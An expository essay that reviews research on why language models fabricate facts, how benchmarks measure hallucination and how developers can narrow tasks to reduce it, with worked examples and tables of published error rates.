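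Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector shown only true statements cannot recognize fabrication unless it could also work out which world is the real one. Earlier research had shown that this is impossible for most collections of worlds. But if the detector also receives statements labelled false, it only has to check whether the language model produces any of them. Any falsehood the model produces will eventually appear among them, so this method always works in the end.

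"In the end" may mean after a very long time, since the theorem doesn't specify how many examples are needed. It also assumes that every label is correct. Human experts can label only a small fraction of all possible false claims, and a label on a claim about one person's birthday doesn't help determine anyone else's.

Declaring a list complete supplies all the missing labels at once. If the airline publishes a timetable of flights 1 to 40 and says it is complete, every higher flight number is labelled false. Reiter's extra set N does the same for a database by turning every unprovable statement into a negative fact. The traveller's notes could list the same forty flights and still provide no negative examples. Karbasi and colleagues don't discuss databases, but their result helps explain why a completeness statement is more useful than a few extra entries.

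A complete list also avoids an objection that Bowen Xu raises against trained detectors. A detector has to classify claims unlike any it saw in training, so it can make the same kind of mistake as the model it checks. Looking up a flight number in a complete timetable doesn't require generalizing from training examples.

### A default of not answering

Anthropic studied one of its smaller models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and reported in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that Claude declines to answer by default. It answers only when a group of features, which are recurring patterns of activity in the network, suppresses that default. This happens when a question concerns something familiar. VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* describes how this can go wrong. The model recognises a name, the default switches off, and the model answers although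 it lacks the particular fact.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al., 2025) reports similar features in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. Some were active when the model recognised the name of, say, an athlete or a film, and others when it did not. By changing this activity, the researchers could make the model refuse questions about people it had facts about, or make up details about people it did not recognise. The features they found in the pretrained model also controlled refusals in the chat version, so post-training seems to have put an existing mechanism to a new use.

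A later forum post, *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, extended the work beyond English. In Arabic, the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and changing the recognition features still affected its answers. This suggests that the features respond to whether a name is familiar, and that a model can recognize a name but have stored a wrong fact about it.

If this holds more widely, the riskiest questions are those that combine familiar names with an obscure fact. The pharmacist's question about two common drugs is an example, because the model will recognise both names whether or not anyone has published a study of their interaction. Models can also fabricate when the name is obscure. In November 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three assistants what "PGGB" stands for. It stands for the Production Guild of Great Britain, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 expanded it to "Privately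 Held Global Growth and Income Fund", and the other two also invented expansions. The detailed evidence for the default comes from small models that are now old, so a developer can't count on the default to stop a current model from guessing.

### Are hallucinations inevitable?

Some theorists argue that no improvement in training or scoring could eliminate hallucinations. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) gives a proof that covers every language model a computer could run. The paper defines hallucination as any difference between a model's output and the one correct output for a given input.

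Their proof takes any collection of models that a program could list in order, and lists all possible questions in order too. It then builds a world in which the correct answer to the first question differs from the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second question differs from the second model's, and so on, so every model on the list is wrong at least once. In a stronger version, the correct answer to each question differs from the answers of all the models up to that point in the list, so every model is wrong on infinitely many questions. To cover every model a computer could run, the proof treats each one as a list of its own, so a world built to make one model wrong need not make another wrong.

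Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the mathematics but deny that it explains the failures of real models. Infinitely many questions can have a tiny total probability. If users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, and so on, then all the questions after the tenth together make up less than one in a thousand of those asked. Suzuki and colleagues prove that enough correct training data can make the probability of a hallucination as low as one likes, whatever the true answers are.

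Suzuki and colleagues' proof uses a program that memorises every question and answer in its training data and returns an empty reply to anything else. The data it needs grows exponentially with the length of the questions. With an alphabet of 27 characters, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible strings of twenty characters. They acknowledge that the requirement is huge, and say that assumptions about natural language could reduce it. An impractical program is enough for their aim, which is to show that when a real model hallucinates, the cause lies in its data or its algorithm.

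Bowen Xu, who did not work on the 2024 proof, objects that its definition counts "I don't know" as an error and that the proof relies on a world designed to defeat the model. He also rejects the optimism of Suzuki and colleagues, who assume that the questions a model meets in use will resemble its training data, because he thinks they will not do so reliably. He separates hallucinations that contradict the training data, which more training can correct, from those that arise when a model extends past experience to a new case. He considers the second kind inevitable because no amount of past experience guarantees what will happen in the next case. His example is Bertrand Russell's turkey, which expects food every morning until the day the farmer kills it.

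The simplest reply is that a model can abstain. Kalai and colleagues describe a system with a question-and-answer database and a calculator. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and work out 3 + 8, and it answers "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates in their sense. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable, "because language models can abstain when uncertain".

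Bowen Xu answers that this gives up generalisation, the ability to handle cases outside the stored examples, which is what makes a learning system useful. If someone tells a system that 1 + 1 = 2 and that x × 2 = x + x, it should be able to work out 1 × 2 instead of replying "I don't know".

That example is weaker than the point it illustrates, because a program like Reiter's could prove the answer from the two statements without guessing. The loss comes when the evidence favours an answer without proving it, as when a doctor recognises a disease from an unusual set of symptoms. A system limited to asserting what it can prove could not state that diagnosis as fact, although it could still offer it as a possibility and label it as uncertain.

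Much of the dispute is about definitions. If every response other than a single correct answer counts as a hallucination, abstention cannot prevent hallucinations, because it is one. But a fabrication is a specific claim stated as fact, so a system can in principle avoid fabricating by saying "I don't know", though this leaves some questions unanswered. With the hospital's formulary, few questions would go unanswered, because a complete list covers almost everything the pharmacist might ask of it. Abstaining sacrifices much more on the question about published interactions, since a system that always abstained would be useless. Bowen Xu himself accepts that in a sufficiently restricted domain, more data and careful engineering can often make hallucinations rare or negligible.

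## How well openness predicts measured fabrication

If openness makes fabrication more likely, error rates should rise from closed tasks to open ones. Several studies let us test this, although none graded its tasks with the five questions above. Their results most strongly support the question about what the model can see. They also include closed tasks on which capable models failed about half the time or more.

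### The wording of questions

In the largest of these studies, Watson and colleagues looked at how people phrase their questions. They drew 369,837 questions from 13 public datasets and had GPT-4o label each one for features such as whether it had a verifiable answer. They then generated six paraphrases of every question and had GPT-4o answer them all. They called a question safe if none of the six answers was a hallucination, borderline if one to three were, and risky if four or more were.

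An automatic check compared each answer with the dataset's reference answer to decide whether it was a hallucination. It gave a weight of 0.6 to the verdict of a language model acting as judge and a combined 0.4 to two measures of textual similarity, and it flagged any answer that scored above 0.5. With those weights the similarity measures can never change the result, so the study in effect measures whether a language model judged each answer correct.

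To link the features to the risk, the researchers fitted the equation

log [ Pr(Y ≤ k) / Pr(Y > k) ] = τₖ − η

where Y is the question's category (0 for safe, 1 for borderline, 2 for risky), τₖ marks the boundary above category k, and η adds up the coefficients of the features that the question has. A feature with coefficient β multiplies the odds of a riskier category by e^β, which statisticians call its odds ratio. For answerability, β is −1.106 and the odds ratio is 0.33. If a question without a verifiable answer had an even chance of being risky, an otherwise similar question with one would have a chance of about 25 per cent. The table applies the same arithmetic to three other features, again starting from an even chance.

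| Feature of the question | Odds ratio | Chance of being risky, if 50% without the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Has a verifiable answer | 0.33 | 25% |
| Names a time, place or condition | 1.05 | 51% |
| Has several nested clauses | 1.76 | 64% |
| Is too vague to have one clear meaning | 2.38 | 70% |

Naming a time, place or condition gave no protection, even though vague questions did badly. "Tell me about Tesla" could concern a car, a company or a share price, and an added detail settles which. Once a question is clear, a further detail such as a year or a country does not supply the answer. When Watson and colleagues compared questions that were alike in their other features, vagueness raised the chance of a risky result by about 20 percentage points, while constraints changed it by less than half a point.

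Answerability is the feature closest to a closed task, but its odds ratio is weaker evidence about openness than it looks. The label covers questions that common knowledge can answer, so it reflects how familiar a question is as well as how closed it is. GPT-4o both assigned the labels and answered the questions, so it may have marked some questions as unanswerable because it could not answer them. Some of its labels were strange, such as marking "Beyoncé would take a break from music in which year?" as unanswerable, although this is an ordinary factual question.

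The scoring may also have produced part of the effect. The judge had instructions to mark an answer wrong whenever the dataset had no reference answer, so a model that correctly replied "cannot be determined" would get the same mark as one that made something up. How much this matters depends on how many questions lacked a reference answer.

About 93 per cent of the questions were answerable, and the rest differed from them in so many other ways that Watson and colleagues gave no causal estimate. The odds ratios in the table come from an analysis that doesn't account for each question's dataset or format. Answerability was still associated with less fabrication when the researchers accounted for these, and when they left out each dataset in turn. All the answers came from one model, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

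### The same questions without the passage

Format made a large difference in the same study. The share of questions that were risky was 8.0 per cent when GPT-4o could take the answer from a passage, 23.1 per cent when it chose from a list of options, and 44.5 per cent when it had neither. The three groups contain mostly different questions, but three of the datasets appear in two formats, so the same questions can be compared across formats.

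*Is There No Such Thing As A Bad Question?* (Watson, Cho and Srishankar, 2024), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, put the same 369,837 questions to GPT-3.5 and gives figures for two of those datasets. One of them, SQuAD 2.0, consists of questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-3.5 answered about nine in ten of these correctly when the prompt included the passage. Without the passage, accuracy fell by 59 per cent, to fewer than four in ten whether the drop is in percentage points or relative to the original accuracy.

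This is good evidence for the second grading question, whether the model can see the facts, though it probably overstates the effect. People wrote the SQuAD questions to go with a passage, and some make little sense alone. One is about what type of forested areas "can be found on the highest terrace", but doesn't say where the terrace is. Removing the passage removes the context needed to understand such a question, as well as the answer.

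The evidence on bounded answers is weaker. GPT-3.5's accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, unexpectedly rose by 9.4 per cent when the options were removed, judged by the most common of its six answers. This is probably because free-form answers were easier to match to the reference than choices of option were. The comparison is therefore of little use in judging whether a fixed list of options reduces fabrication.

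### Worlds in which every fact is known

Liu and colleagues designed HalluWorld so that they could change what a model sees and still know the right answer to every question. Its gridworlds are small maps of rooms, doors and objects, with 839 questions across 33 levels. Another 350 questions are about chess games, and 529 are about terminal records that a weaker model produced while attempting 110 software tasks. Its definition of hallucination includes miscounting, such as counting 15 blue balls when there are 14.

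The table gives the error rates of GPT-5.5, the best model overall in all three settings, when it could reason before answering.

| What the question requires | Gridworlds | Chess | Terminal records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading off a fact in view | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Keeping track of earlier events | 5.9% | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| Working out what an action causes | 25.3% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Combining several of these skills | 2.7% | 0.0% | 1.9% |
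| Recognising the limits of the evidence | 0.1% | not asked | 23.1% |

The top row matches the prediction based on openness. When the fact is in view and the model only has to report it, a strong model almost never gets it wrong. Slightly older models made this error more often. GPT-4o misreported 10.0 per cent of visible facts in the gridworlds and 35.2 per cent in the terminal records.

The bottom row fits less well. The model lacks some of the facts in both settings, so if openness were all that mattered, the two rates would be similar. But in the gridworlds, most models did better on these questions than on any other kind.

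Several differences between the settings help explain the gap. Terminal records are 30,000 to 60,000 characters long, and the researchers cut the middle out of longer ones. A language model wrote the terminal questions and rated their difficulty, and Liu and colleagues kept only those with high ratings. They describe no such filter for the gridworlds. The terminal category is also broader than "cannot be determined". In both examples the paper prints, the correct answer is that the record contradicts a claim. One asks whether a saved model contains updates from training, when the script that produced it never trained anything. Some of the 23.1 per cent may therefore be ordinary misreadings of a long record.

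Skill at abstaining in a simple setting did not carry over to a complex one. GLM-5, an open-weight model, made no errors on the gridworld questions about uncertainty, although it misreported 19.8 per cent of the facts in plain view. On the terminal questions about uncertainty, it was wrong 33.7 per cent of the time. A developer who tests whether a model admits ignorance on short, simple inputs therefore learns little about how it will behave with a long case file.

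The 25.3 per cent in the third row is an error rate on closed questions, where the rules of each gridworld determine the answer. In one level, water rises by a row at every step, and the model has to say which squares will still be passable later. Given the same facts, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no errors on this level, while OpenAI's o3 got 43.3 per cent wrong.

Chess remains the clearest example of a closed task that a model can still get wrong. GPT-5.5 got 0.3 per cent of all the chess questions wrong with reasoning and 48.3 per cent without it. Some of those questions listed only the moves, without showing the board. On questions that showed the board and asked about the position one or two moves later, it got 1.0 per cent wrong with reasoning and 43.0 per cent without it.

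### One older model across nine tasks

HalluWorld uses artificial settings, and its questions all have short answers. HALOGEN, published in 2025, covers tasks closer to everyday use, although the models it tested are now old. Ravichander and colleagues split each response into separate claims and measured the share that the checker could not support. They averaged that share over the responses in which the model did not decline to answer. GPT-4's results were as follows.

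| Task | Claims counted as hallucinated | Prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise a news article | 3% | 100% |
| Import packages in a Python program | 4% | 100% |
| Simplify a text | 5% | 100% |
| Write a biography | 13% | 95% |
| Find references that support a false claim | 33% | 48% |
| Count and list the items that meet a condition | 63% | 100% |
| List more items than exist | 65% | 39% |
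| Answer yes or no, with a justification | 86% | 100% |
| Describe a meeting that never took place | 100% | 0% |

Ravichander and colleagues give the range of fabrication rates as 4 to 86 per cent, although their figure for summaries is 3 per cent. Some of the results in the table follow the openness of the task. GPT-4 did best when it was given the text, less well on biographies from memory, and worse still on references.

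Openness does not explain the 86 per cent figure. The questions behind it are whether a number is prime, whether a senator from a given state attended a given college, and whether a series of flights links two cities. Each has only two possible answers, and anyone can check which is right. As with the chess questions, a likely cause is that the model had to answer before working out the problem, since the prompts ask for "yes" or "no" first and the justification afterwards.

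The answer key makes the figure still harder to interpret. The correct answer is "yes" to every prime-number question and "no" to every other question in the set, so a model that favours one answer can score very well or very badly regardless of its knowledge. RedPajama 3B, one of the weakest models in the study overall, had the lowest rate, at 39 per cent.

Ravichander and colleagues also ranked the 14 models on each task and found that no task's ranking predicted the others well. The rankings for summaries and simplified texts were similar, but the ranking for biographies was a poorer guide to the rest. Ranking first at summaries is therefore not a good reason to choose a model for legal research. The result doesn't show whether the same tasks are hard for most models, which matters more for a theory about tasks.

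### What the percentage is a share of

GPT-4 behaved almost perfectly when asked about famous meetings between people whose lives never overlapped, declining nearly every time. The 100 per cent in the last row of the table covers only the very few responses in which it did not decline, so the row seems to show the model at its worst. Any comparison between benchmarks can mislead in the same way.

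A publisher could report any of three hallucination rates from the SimpleQA results in the previous section, depending on the denominator.

| Wrong answers as a share of | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 77% | 21% |
| Questions the model tried to answer | 79% | 57% |
| Questions the model did not get right | 97% | 25% |

The first rate measures how often the model gives a wrong answer. The second measures how reliable its answers are when it gives one, and GPT-5-mini looks much less impressive on this measure. The third measures how often the model guesses when it lacks the right answer. All three are legitimate, but figures for different rates cannot be usefully compared.

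The most recent scores on recall without sources come from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that forms part of a wider index of model ability. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes version 1.1 as 3,000 private questions that models answer in their own words and without tools. The task is open in that the model has no source material to work from, but each question has a reference answer and the response is short. Artificial Analysis (2026) explains that the new version drops public questions and those that had become too easy, and corrects others that were ambiguous or wrong, so its scores are not comparable with those from the earlier version.

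Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate among models that answer at least 45 per cent of the questions correctly. The headline suggests that the model is wrong on 4.2 per cent of all questions, which is the highest possible figure under any of the three definitions in the table. If the rate is instead a share of the questions the model did not get right, which are at most 55 per cent of the total, the model is wrong on no more than 2.3 per cent of all questions.

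That is a low rate for a model working from memory alone, and it is evidence against the idea that an empty view always leads to fabrication. Unless Gemini 4 Carbon knew nearly all the answers, it must have declined many of the questions it could not answer. Artificial Analysis's scoring may encourage this. Accuracy contributes 10 per cent of the overall index, and avoiding hallucination contributes another 5 per cent. If the hallucination rate is a share of all questions, a guess raises the expected score only when it has more than a one-in-three chance of being right. Most benchmarks reward any guess.

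The score is for the best model in its group, on questions with definite answers. It does not measure how the same model would do on a biography or a list of references.

A direct test of openness in current models would compare AA-Omniscience with a benchmark in which the model answers from a supplied text, such as FACTS Grounding or Vectara's summarisation test. The comparison would need the same model and the same denominator, because some tests report the share of statements that are unsupported and others report the share of summaries that contain at least one unsupported statement. If each summary has ten statements, a rate of 3 per cent by the first method becomes about 26 per cent by the second, by the earlier formula for independent errors. A reader who compared that 26 per cent with a 4.2 per cent rate on recall could wrongly conclude that a model fabricates more when it is given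 the text.

### When the scorer assumes a complete list

A benchmark also needs some way to decide that a claim is false. On open tasks, scorers often make the closed-world assumption, treating anything missing from a list as false even though the list is incomplete. HALOGEN does this with Semantic Scholar for references and the Python Package Index for software. The judge in the study of question wording similarly treated a missing reference answer as proof that the model was wrong.

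The size of the resulting error is easy to work out. Suppose that a model invents a fraction f of the items it names, and that the list contains a fraction c of the real ones. If no invented item matches the list by accident, the measured rate of invention is

m = 1 − c(1 − f)

If the index holds every real paper, its coverage, c, is 1 and the measured fabrication rate equals the true rate. If it holds 90 per cent of real papers and the model invents 5 per cent of its references, the measured rate is 14.5 per cent, almost three times the true rate.

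Complete lists exist mainly for closed tasks, so this error tends to grow with openness. Even if models fabricated equally often on every task, open tasks would appear to produce more fabrication. Part of any measured link between openness and fabrication may therefore come from the scoring.

The share of measured fabrication that comes from gaps in the index depends on the task. GPT-4's measured fabrication rate for references was 33 per cent. If the Semantic Scholar index held 90 per cent of the real papers that GPT-4 named, the true rate would be about 26 per cent. Gaps could explain the whole 33 per cent only if the index lacked a third of those papers. They could inflate this result considerably, but they are unlikely to account for most of it.

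The rate for packages is much less reliable. It was only 4 per cent, so a list that lacked one real package in 25 could produce it even if the model invented nothing. GPT-4 named 25 distinct packages that the checker could not find. Ravichander and colleagues searched for them in OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages that stood in for the model's undisclosed training data, and found 13. Besides win32com, the five examples printed in the paper include geometry_msgs and moveit_msgs, which are real components of a robotics toolkit called ROS.

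A package's presence in web text does not prove that the model's code would run. When the researchers looked more closely at a few packages for each model, they found that some were obsolete and others were the names of functions inside a different package. A programmer would count some of these as errors and others as harmless. Checking the index alone is not enough to tell them apart from packages that never existed.

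Scoring can also miss fabrications, such as when a model attributes a false claim to a real paper. On the tasks with a source text, the checker is a language model, and it agreed with human annotators on 91 of 100 claims from summaries. With that much disagreement, a measured rate of 3 per cent could easily be several points too high or too low. GPT-4's rates for summaries, packages and simplified texts, at 3, 4 and 5 per cent, are therefore too close to rank.

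HalluWorld avoids the problem because its list of facts is complete, which is a good reason to give its results more weight than its artificial settings might suggest.

### Difficulty, length and familiarity

Difficulty is the strongest alternative to openness as an explanation of why a model gets things wrong. In HalluWorld, Liu and colleagues presented largely the same gridworld scenes as either a list of objects or a map drawn in keyboard characters. GPT-4o's error rate was 6.8 per cent with the list and 13.6 per cent with the map. The change of format neither added nor removed facts, so openness cannot explain the difference.

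More reasoning does not always help a model with difficult tasks, despite the results for chess. On the gridworld questions about causes and effects, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong 19.7 per cent of the time without extended reasoning and 27.1 per cent of the time with the maximum amount. Liu and colleagues suggest that a long chain of reasoning gives the model more chances to invent plausible intermediate steps. If so, a model can fabricate in its reasoning on a closed task even when it has every fact it needs.

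The effect of length on fabrication varies. Across all the questions in the study of wording, longer ones were slightly less risky, with an odds ratio of 0.81, but among questions without a passage or options, the risk rose with length. This is probably because the researchers counted the passage as part of the length, so many of the longest inputs supplied the facts needed to answer. In HalluWorld's terminal records, errors about uncertainty became more common as the number of commands grew, while most other kinds of error stayed level or rose only mildly. In a longer record, there is more to check before concluding that something is missing.

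Familiarity is harder to assess, because few studies measure it directly. In the study of wording, neither technical vocabulary nor the presence of a name made any real difference, and rare words raised the odds of a riskier result by only 10 per cent. These are crude measures of familiarity, since a question can name either Barack Obama or an obscure local councillor. The low rate for Python packages suggests more strongly that familiarity matters. GPT-4 named the packages from memory, which makes the task fairly open, but most programs rely on a small number of popular packages that would have appeared many times in its training data.

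Even so, a model can get a fact wrong after training on a text that states it. Ravichander and colleagues looked at cases where Llama models gave the wrong college for US senators. The correct college often appeared in C4, a large collection of web text that the researchers treated as a likely source of the models' training data. A model is more likely to answer correctly about familiar material, but it has to recall the fact rather than copy it from a passage in the prompt.

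The question about the model's view therefore has the best evidence of the five grading questions. Strong models rarely misreport a fact they can see, and GPT-3.5 lost more than half its accuracy on the same questions when the researchers removed the passage. The evidence on the other questions is either indirect or confounded with difficulty, which can have just as large an effect, as GPT-5.5's chess results show. A developer can use a task's openness to work out which facts the model will lack, but not how often it will make errors. The same model's error rates differed by more than a hundredfold between HalluWorld's two sets of questions about the limits of the evidence.

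## Narrowing the task

A developer who knows which facts a model will lack can often redesign the task so that the model lacks fewer of them. For example, the pharmacist's question about whether any published study has reported an interaction between two drugs is open because nobody has a list of every study. The hospital could instead buy a handbook of drug interactions and have the assistant answer only whether the current edition lists one for this pair. That question can be closed, but the developer still has to give the model the right entry, limit what it may answer, keep the answer short and send other questions elsewhere. These steps take work, and part of the task can stay open even when the task looks narrow.

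### Fixing what counts as true

The developer first chooses a collection to serve as the reference world, such as one edition of the handbook or this morning's formulary. A completeness statement then lists the kinds of fact for which a missing entry means "no". After that, anyone can check an answer against the collection and get the same result.

The drawback is that the pharmacist learns only what the handbook says. Patients care whether the drugs interact, and a study may have appeared after the handbook went to press. The hospital also has to keep replacing old editions, and a test that uses an old edition as its answer key will not detect that the edition is outdated.

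Some questions remain open-ended even when the collection of sources is fixed. LexisNexis, a legal publisher, advertised that its AI research tool's answers were "grounded in the closed universe of authoritative content", and its competitors made similar promises. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three of these products and GPT-4 on more than 200 legal questions and reviewed the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or falsely claimed that a source supported a statement. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about 17 per cent of the questions, and Thomson Reuters's Westlaw tool on about 33 per cent. GPT-4, which had no legal database, hallucinated more often than all three.

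Even a complete database of judgments contains statements about the law that are no longer true, because judges develop the law over many opinions and later ones overrule earlier ones. In a trial before the main study, Lexis+ AI answered a question with the "undue burden" standard from *Casey*, an abortion case that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. A system can use the database to check whether the court decided *Casey*, but not which standard applies today, unless somebody has also recorded which decisions still stand. Magesh and colleagues add that for a novel question, there may be no set of documents that contains a definitive answer. The products they tested are now more than two years old, but a better model would not remove that difficulty.

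### Putting the facts in view

If the collection is small, the developer can put all of it in the prompt. If it is a table, an ordinary database query can find the entry. For large collections of prose, most developers use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program picks passages that resemble the question and adds them to the prompt. The model then answers from those passages, which may not contain the answer.

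Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, studied what models do in that case. They call a context sufficient if the information in it supports a plausible answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to say which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient. The test doesn't require knowing the right answer, so a developer can run it in a live system, but a passage with the wrong answer also passes. Gemini 1.5 Pro sorted the contexts and agreed with human labels on 93 per cent of 115 difficult examples.

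Musique is a set of questions that each require several facts. Although each question came with 20 snippets of text, the text was insufficient to answer 55.4 per cent of them. Adding text made the models more accurate overall but less likely to decline to answer.

| Model | Declined without retrieved text | Declined with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
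| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |

Part of this fall is welcome because the models could now answer some questions correctly, but they also gave many wrong answers when the text was insufficient. Joren and colleagues suggest that any text may raise a model's confidence. These wrong answers are hard for a user to notice because they come with a passage on the right subject.

Newer models do better on at least one version of the problem. Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench*, updated in August 2026, includes 204 questions about a metric that does not appear in the document. GPT-5.5 scored 98.1 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4 per cent. The gap between these two strong models is a reason to test whichever model will be deployed.

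A cautious developer could make the system decline to answer whenever the context is insufficient. This would sacrifice many correct answers, because the models in Joren and colleagues' study answered 35 to 62 per cent of such questions correctly. In some cases the model could answer without the context, and in others it had a 50 per cent chance of guessing a yes-or-no answer correctly. A hospital might still accept the loss, since a pharmacist could not use the retrieved text to tell those correct answers from the wrong ones.

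Web search gives a model far more text to consult, but the set of sources is not fixed. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measured how web search affects hallucination. The study used 950 opening questions about legal cases, academic research, medical guidelines and coding, and a language model added two follow-up questions to each conversation. The models had to cite a source for every factual claim, except on the coding questions. An automatic judge then looked up the sources, reading the full text where it could, and counted a claim as hallucinated if the citation was wrong or the source did not support the claim. For coding, it counted a response as hallucinated if it used a package, function or argument that does not exist.

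| Hallucination rate | GPT-5.2-thinking | With search | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research questions | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Coding | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search helped most on research and medicine. The two small rises in the table could be due to chance, but search clearly helped much less on law. Most of the legal questions came from Magesh and colleagues, so the newer models were tested on the kinds of question that the commercial tools had got wrong. The two studies' rates are not comparable, though, because one is per answer and the other per claim. These figures are also strict, because a true claim with the wrong citation counts as hallucinated and the questions concentrate on material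 that rarely appears online. Both models now have successors.

In a conversation, the model's input includes its own earlier answers. Fan and colleagues found that between 3 and 20 per cent of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later. A developer can avoid this by starting a new conversation for each question, but the user then has to repeat any background the model needs.

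### Limiting the possible answers

Once the model has the facts in its context, the developer can restrict it to choosing from a list or quoting a source. For a fixed list, software can block every continuation that would lead to an unlisted answer as the model writes. For a quotation, a program can search the source for the quoted words and reject the answer if they are not there.

Restricting the model to a list of answers also rules out correct answers that aren't on the list, and qualified ones such as "only at high doses". If the right answer is missing, the model will pick a wrong one that looks valid.

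*No One Size Fits All* (Cho, Watson and colleagues, 2026) reports GPT-4o's accuracy on two sets of questions, with and without a list of options. On TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, accuracy rose from 49.6 per cent without options to 80.7 per cent with them. On SciQ, the science questions from the earlier GPT-3.5 study, it rose from 71.2 to 77.5 per cent.

Lucky guesses could explain all of the smaller gain, on SciQ, where each question has four options. If GPT-4o had guessed blindly on the 28.8 per cent of questions it got wrong without options, it would have got a quarter of them right and scored 78.4 per cent. About 62 per cent of such guesses would have to be right to explain the TruthfulQA gain, so the options there probably helped the model recognise the right answer. Both tests always included the right answer among the options, but a deployed system's list may omit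 it, so that list needs a "none of these" option.

### Forms that force an answer

Developers often have a model fill in a form, because other software can then process the result. Consider an invoice with an issue date of 3 March and no due date. If the software accepts only a date in the second line, this form leaves the model no truthful way to complete it:

```
invoice_number    text, required
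due_date          date, required
```

The model might enter 3 March, or add the customary thirty days. The following version gives it an alternative, and asks for evidence:

```
invoice_number    text, or "not stated"
due_date          date, or "not stated"
due_date_quote    the words on the invoice that give the due date, or "none"
```

The extra value is easy to add, but whoever built the payment system now has to decide how to handle it. The first form fails without raising an error, because every line contains a valid entry. A developer can look for this failure by testing the form on documents that lack the field, or by checking whether the form always fills in a field that real documents often omit.

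Telling a model to leave fields blank when a value is missing can also reduce fabrication. *Calling the AI bluff*, a September 2026 test by the AI services marketplace Earn Honest Dollar, used pairs of web pages that differed in a single row. Only one page in each pair gave the requested value, but both contained a decoy, such as "Was $493.00" on a page without a current price. Sixteen models filled in the fields with and without an instruction to return null (no value) for anything the page did not give, and not to guess. The instruction cut the share of missing values they made up from 70.7 per cent (405 of 573) to 20.2 per cent (116 of 574). All 16 models gave $493 as the price without the instruction, but only one did so with it.

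Even with the instruction, the best two models each made up one of about 36 missing values, while the worst made up 19. The marketplace wrote the pages itself, designed them as traps and ran each model only once, so these are not rates to expect on ordinary websites. But the instruction's effect is too large to dismiss, and every model did better with it.

The decoys also show a limit of quotation. Firecrawl, a commercial extraction service, filled in 24 of 36 missing fields, all with values that were on the page. A program that only checked whether each value appeared there would have accepted them all. The due_date_quote line in the second form helps only if a person or program reads the quoted words, "Issued 3 March", and recognizes that they don't give a due date.

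### Real names attached to false claims

Narrowing a task can prevent a model from naming things that do not exist and from making false claims about real things. Developers and vendors often treat success at one as success at both. Checking output against a list, such as looking up every cited paper in an index, catches invented papers but not false claims about real ones.

Fan and colleagues give an example involving SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions on which OpenAI's models often guessed. A model claimed that SimpleQA's questions cover time-sensitive knowledge and cited the SimpleQA paper, which actually requires questions whose answers do not change over time. Checking the reference list would not reveal this error, because the paper exists and the reference to it is correct.

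The researchers recorded the two kinds of error separately for the research questions. A claim counts as hallucinated if it has either one, so subtracting the share of claims with a bad reference from the total hallucinated share leaves the share that cite a real source that does not support them.

| | Bad reference | Real reference, unsupported claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
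| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |

Search removed most of GPT-5.2-thinking's references to nonexistent sources, but almost half of its claims still cited real work that did not support them. Checking only whether the sources existed would have made the problem look nearly solved. Claude improved on both measures. Fan and colleagues point out that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found, and that Claude cited encyclopedias more often, whereas GPT cited papers. A model that can find a paper's title but not read the paper can cite a real source but has to guess what it says.

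The second column is less certain than the first. On a sample of about 120 claims, the judge agreed with human annotators about references 97.0 per cent of the time, but about content only 87.9 per cent of the time. Errors at that rate are too few to explain the 46 per cent figure, but they could meaningfully affect smaller ones.

Checking citations against a more detailed list catches more fabrications. In one of Magesh and colleagues' examples, Westlaw's tool described a paragraph of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure that does not exist. To reject the citation, a program would have had to look up the paragraph, not just the Rules. But even a complete list of paragraphs can't be used to detect when a model has misread a real one.

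Catching that requires comparing the claim with the source. Earn an Honest Dollar tested this by asking GPT-6 Luna, an inexpensive model, whether each page supported the value an extractor returned. The model caught 38 of 49 made-up values and rejected none of the 47 correct ones on which it gave a verdict. Checking all 126 distinct values cost less than a cent. The filter is worthwhile, but it let through 11 false values on short pages, where the comparison is about as easy as it can be.

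### Asking for fewer claims

The simplest way to reduce the number of claims in an answer is to ask for less. A pharmacist could ask "Does the handbook list an interaction, and how severe is it?" instead of "Tell me about these two drugs." The model then makes fewer claims that could be wrong, and the pharmacist has fewer to check.

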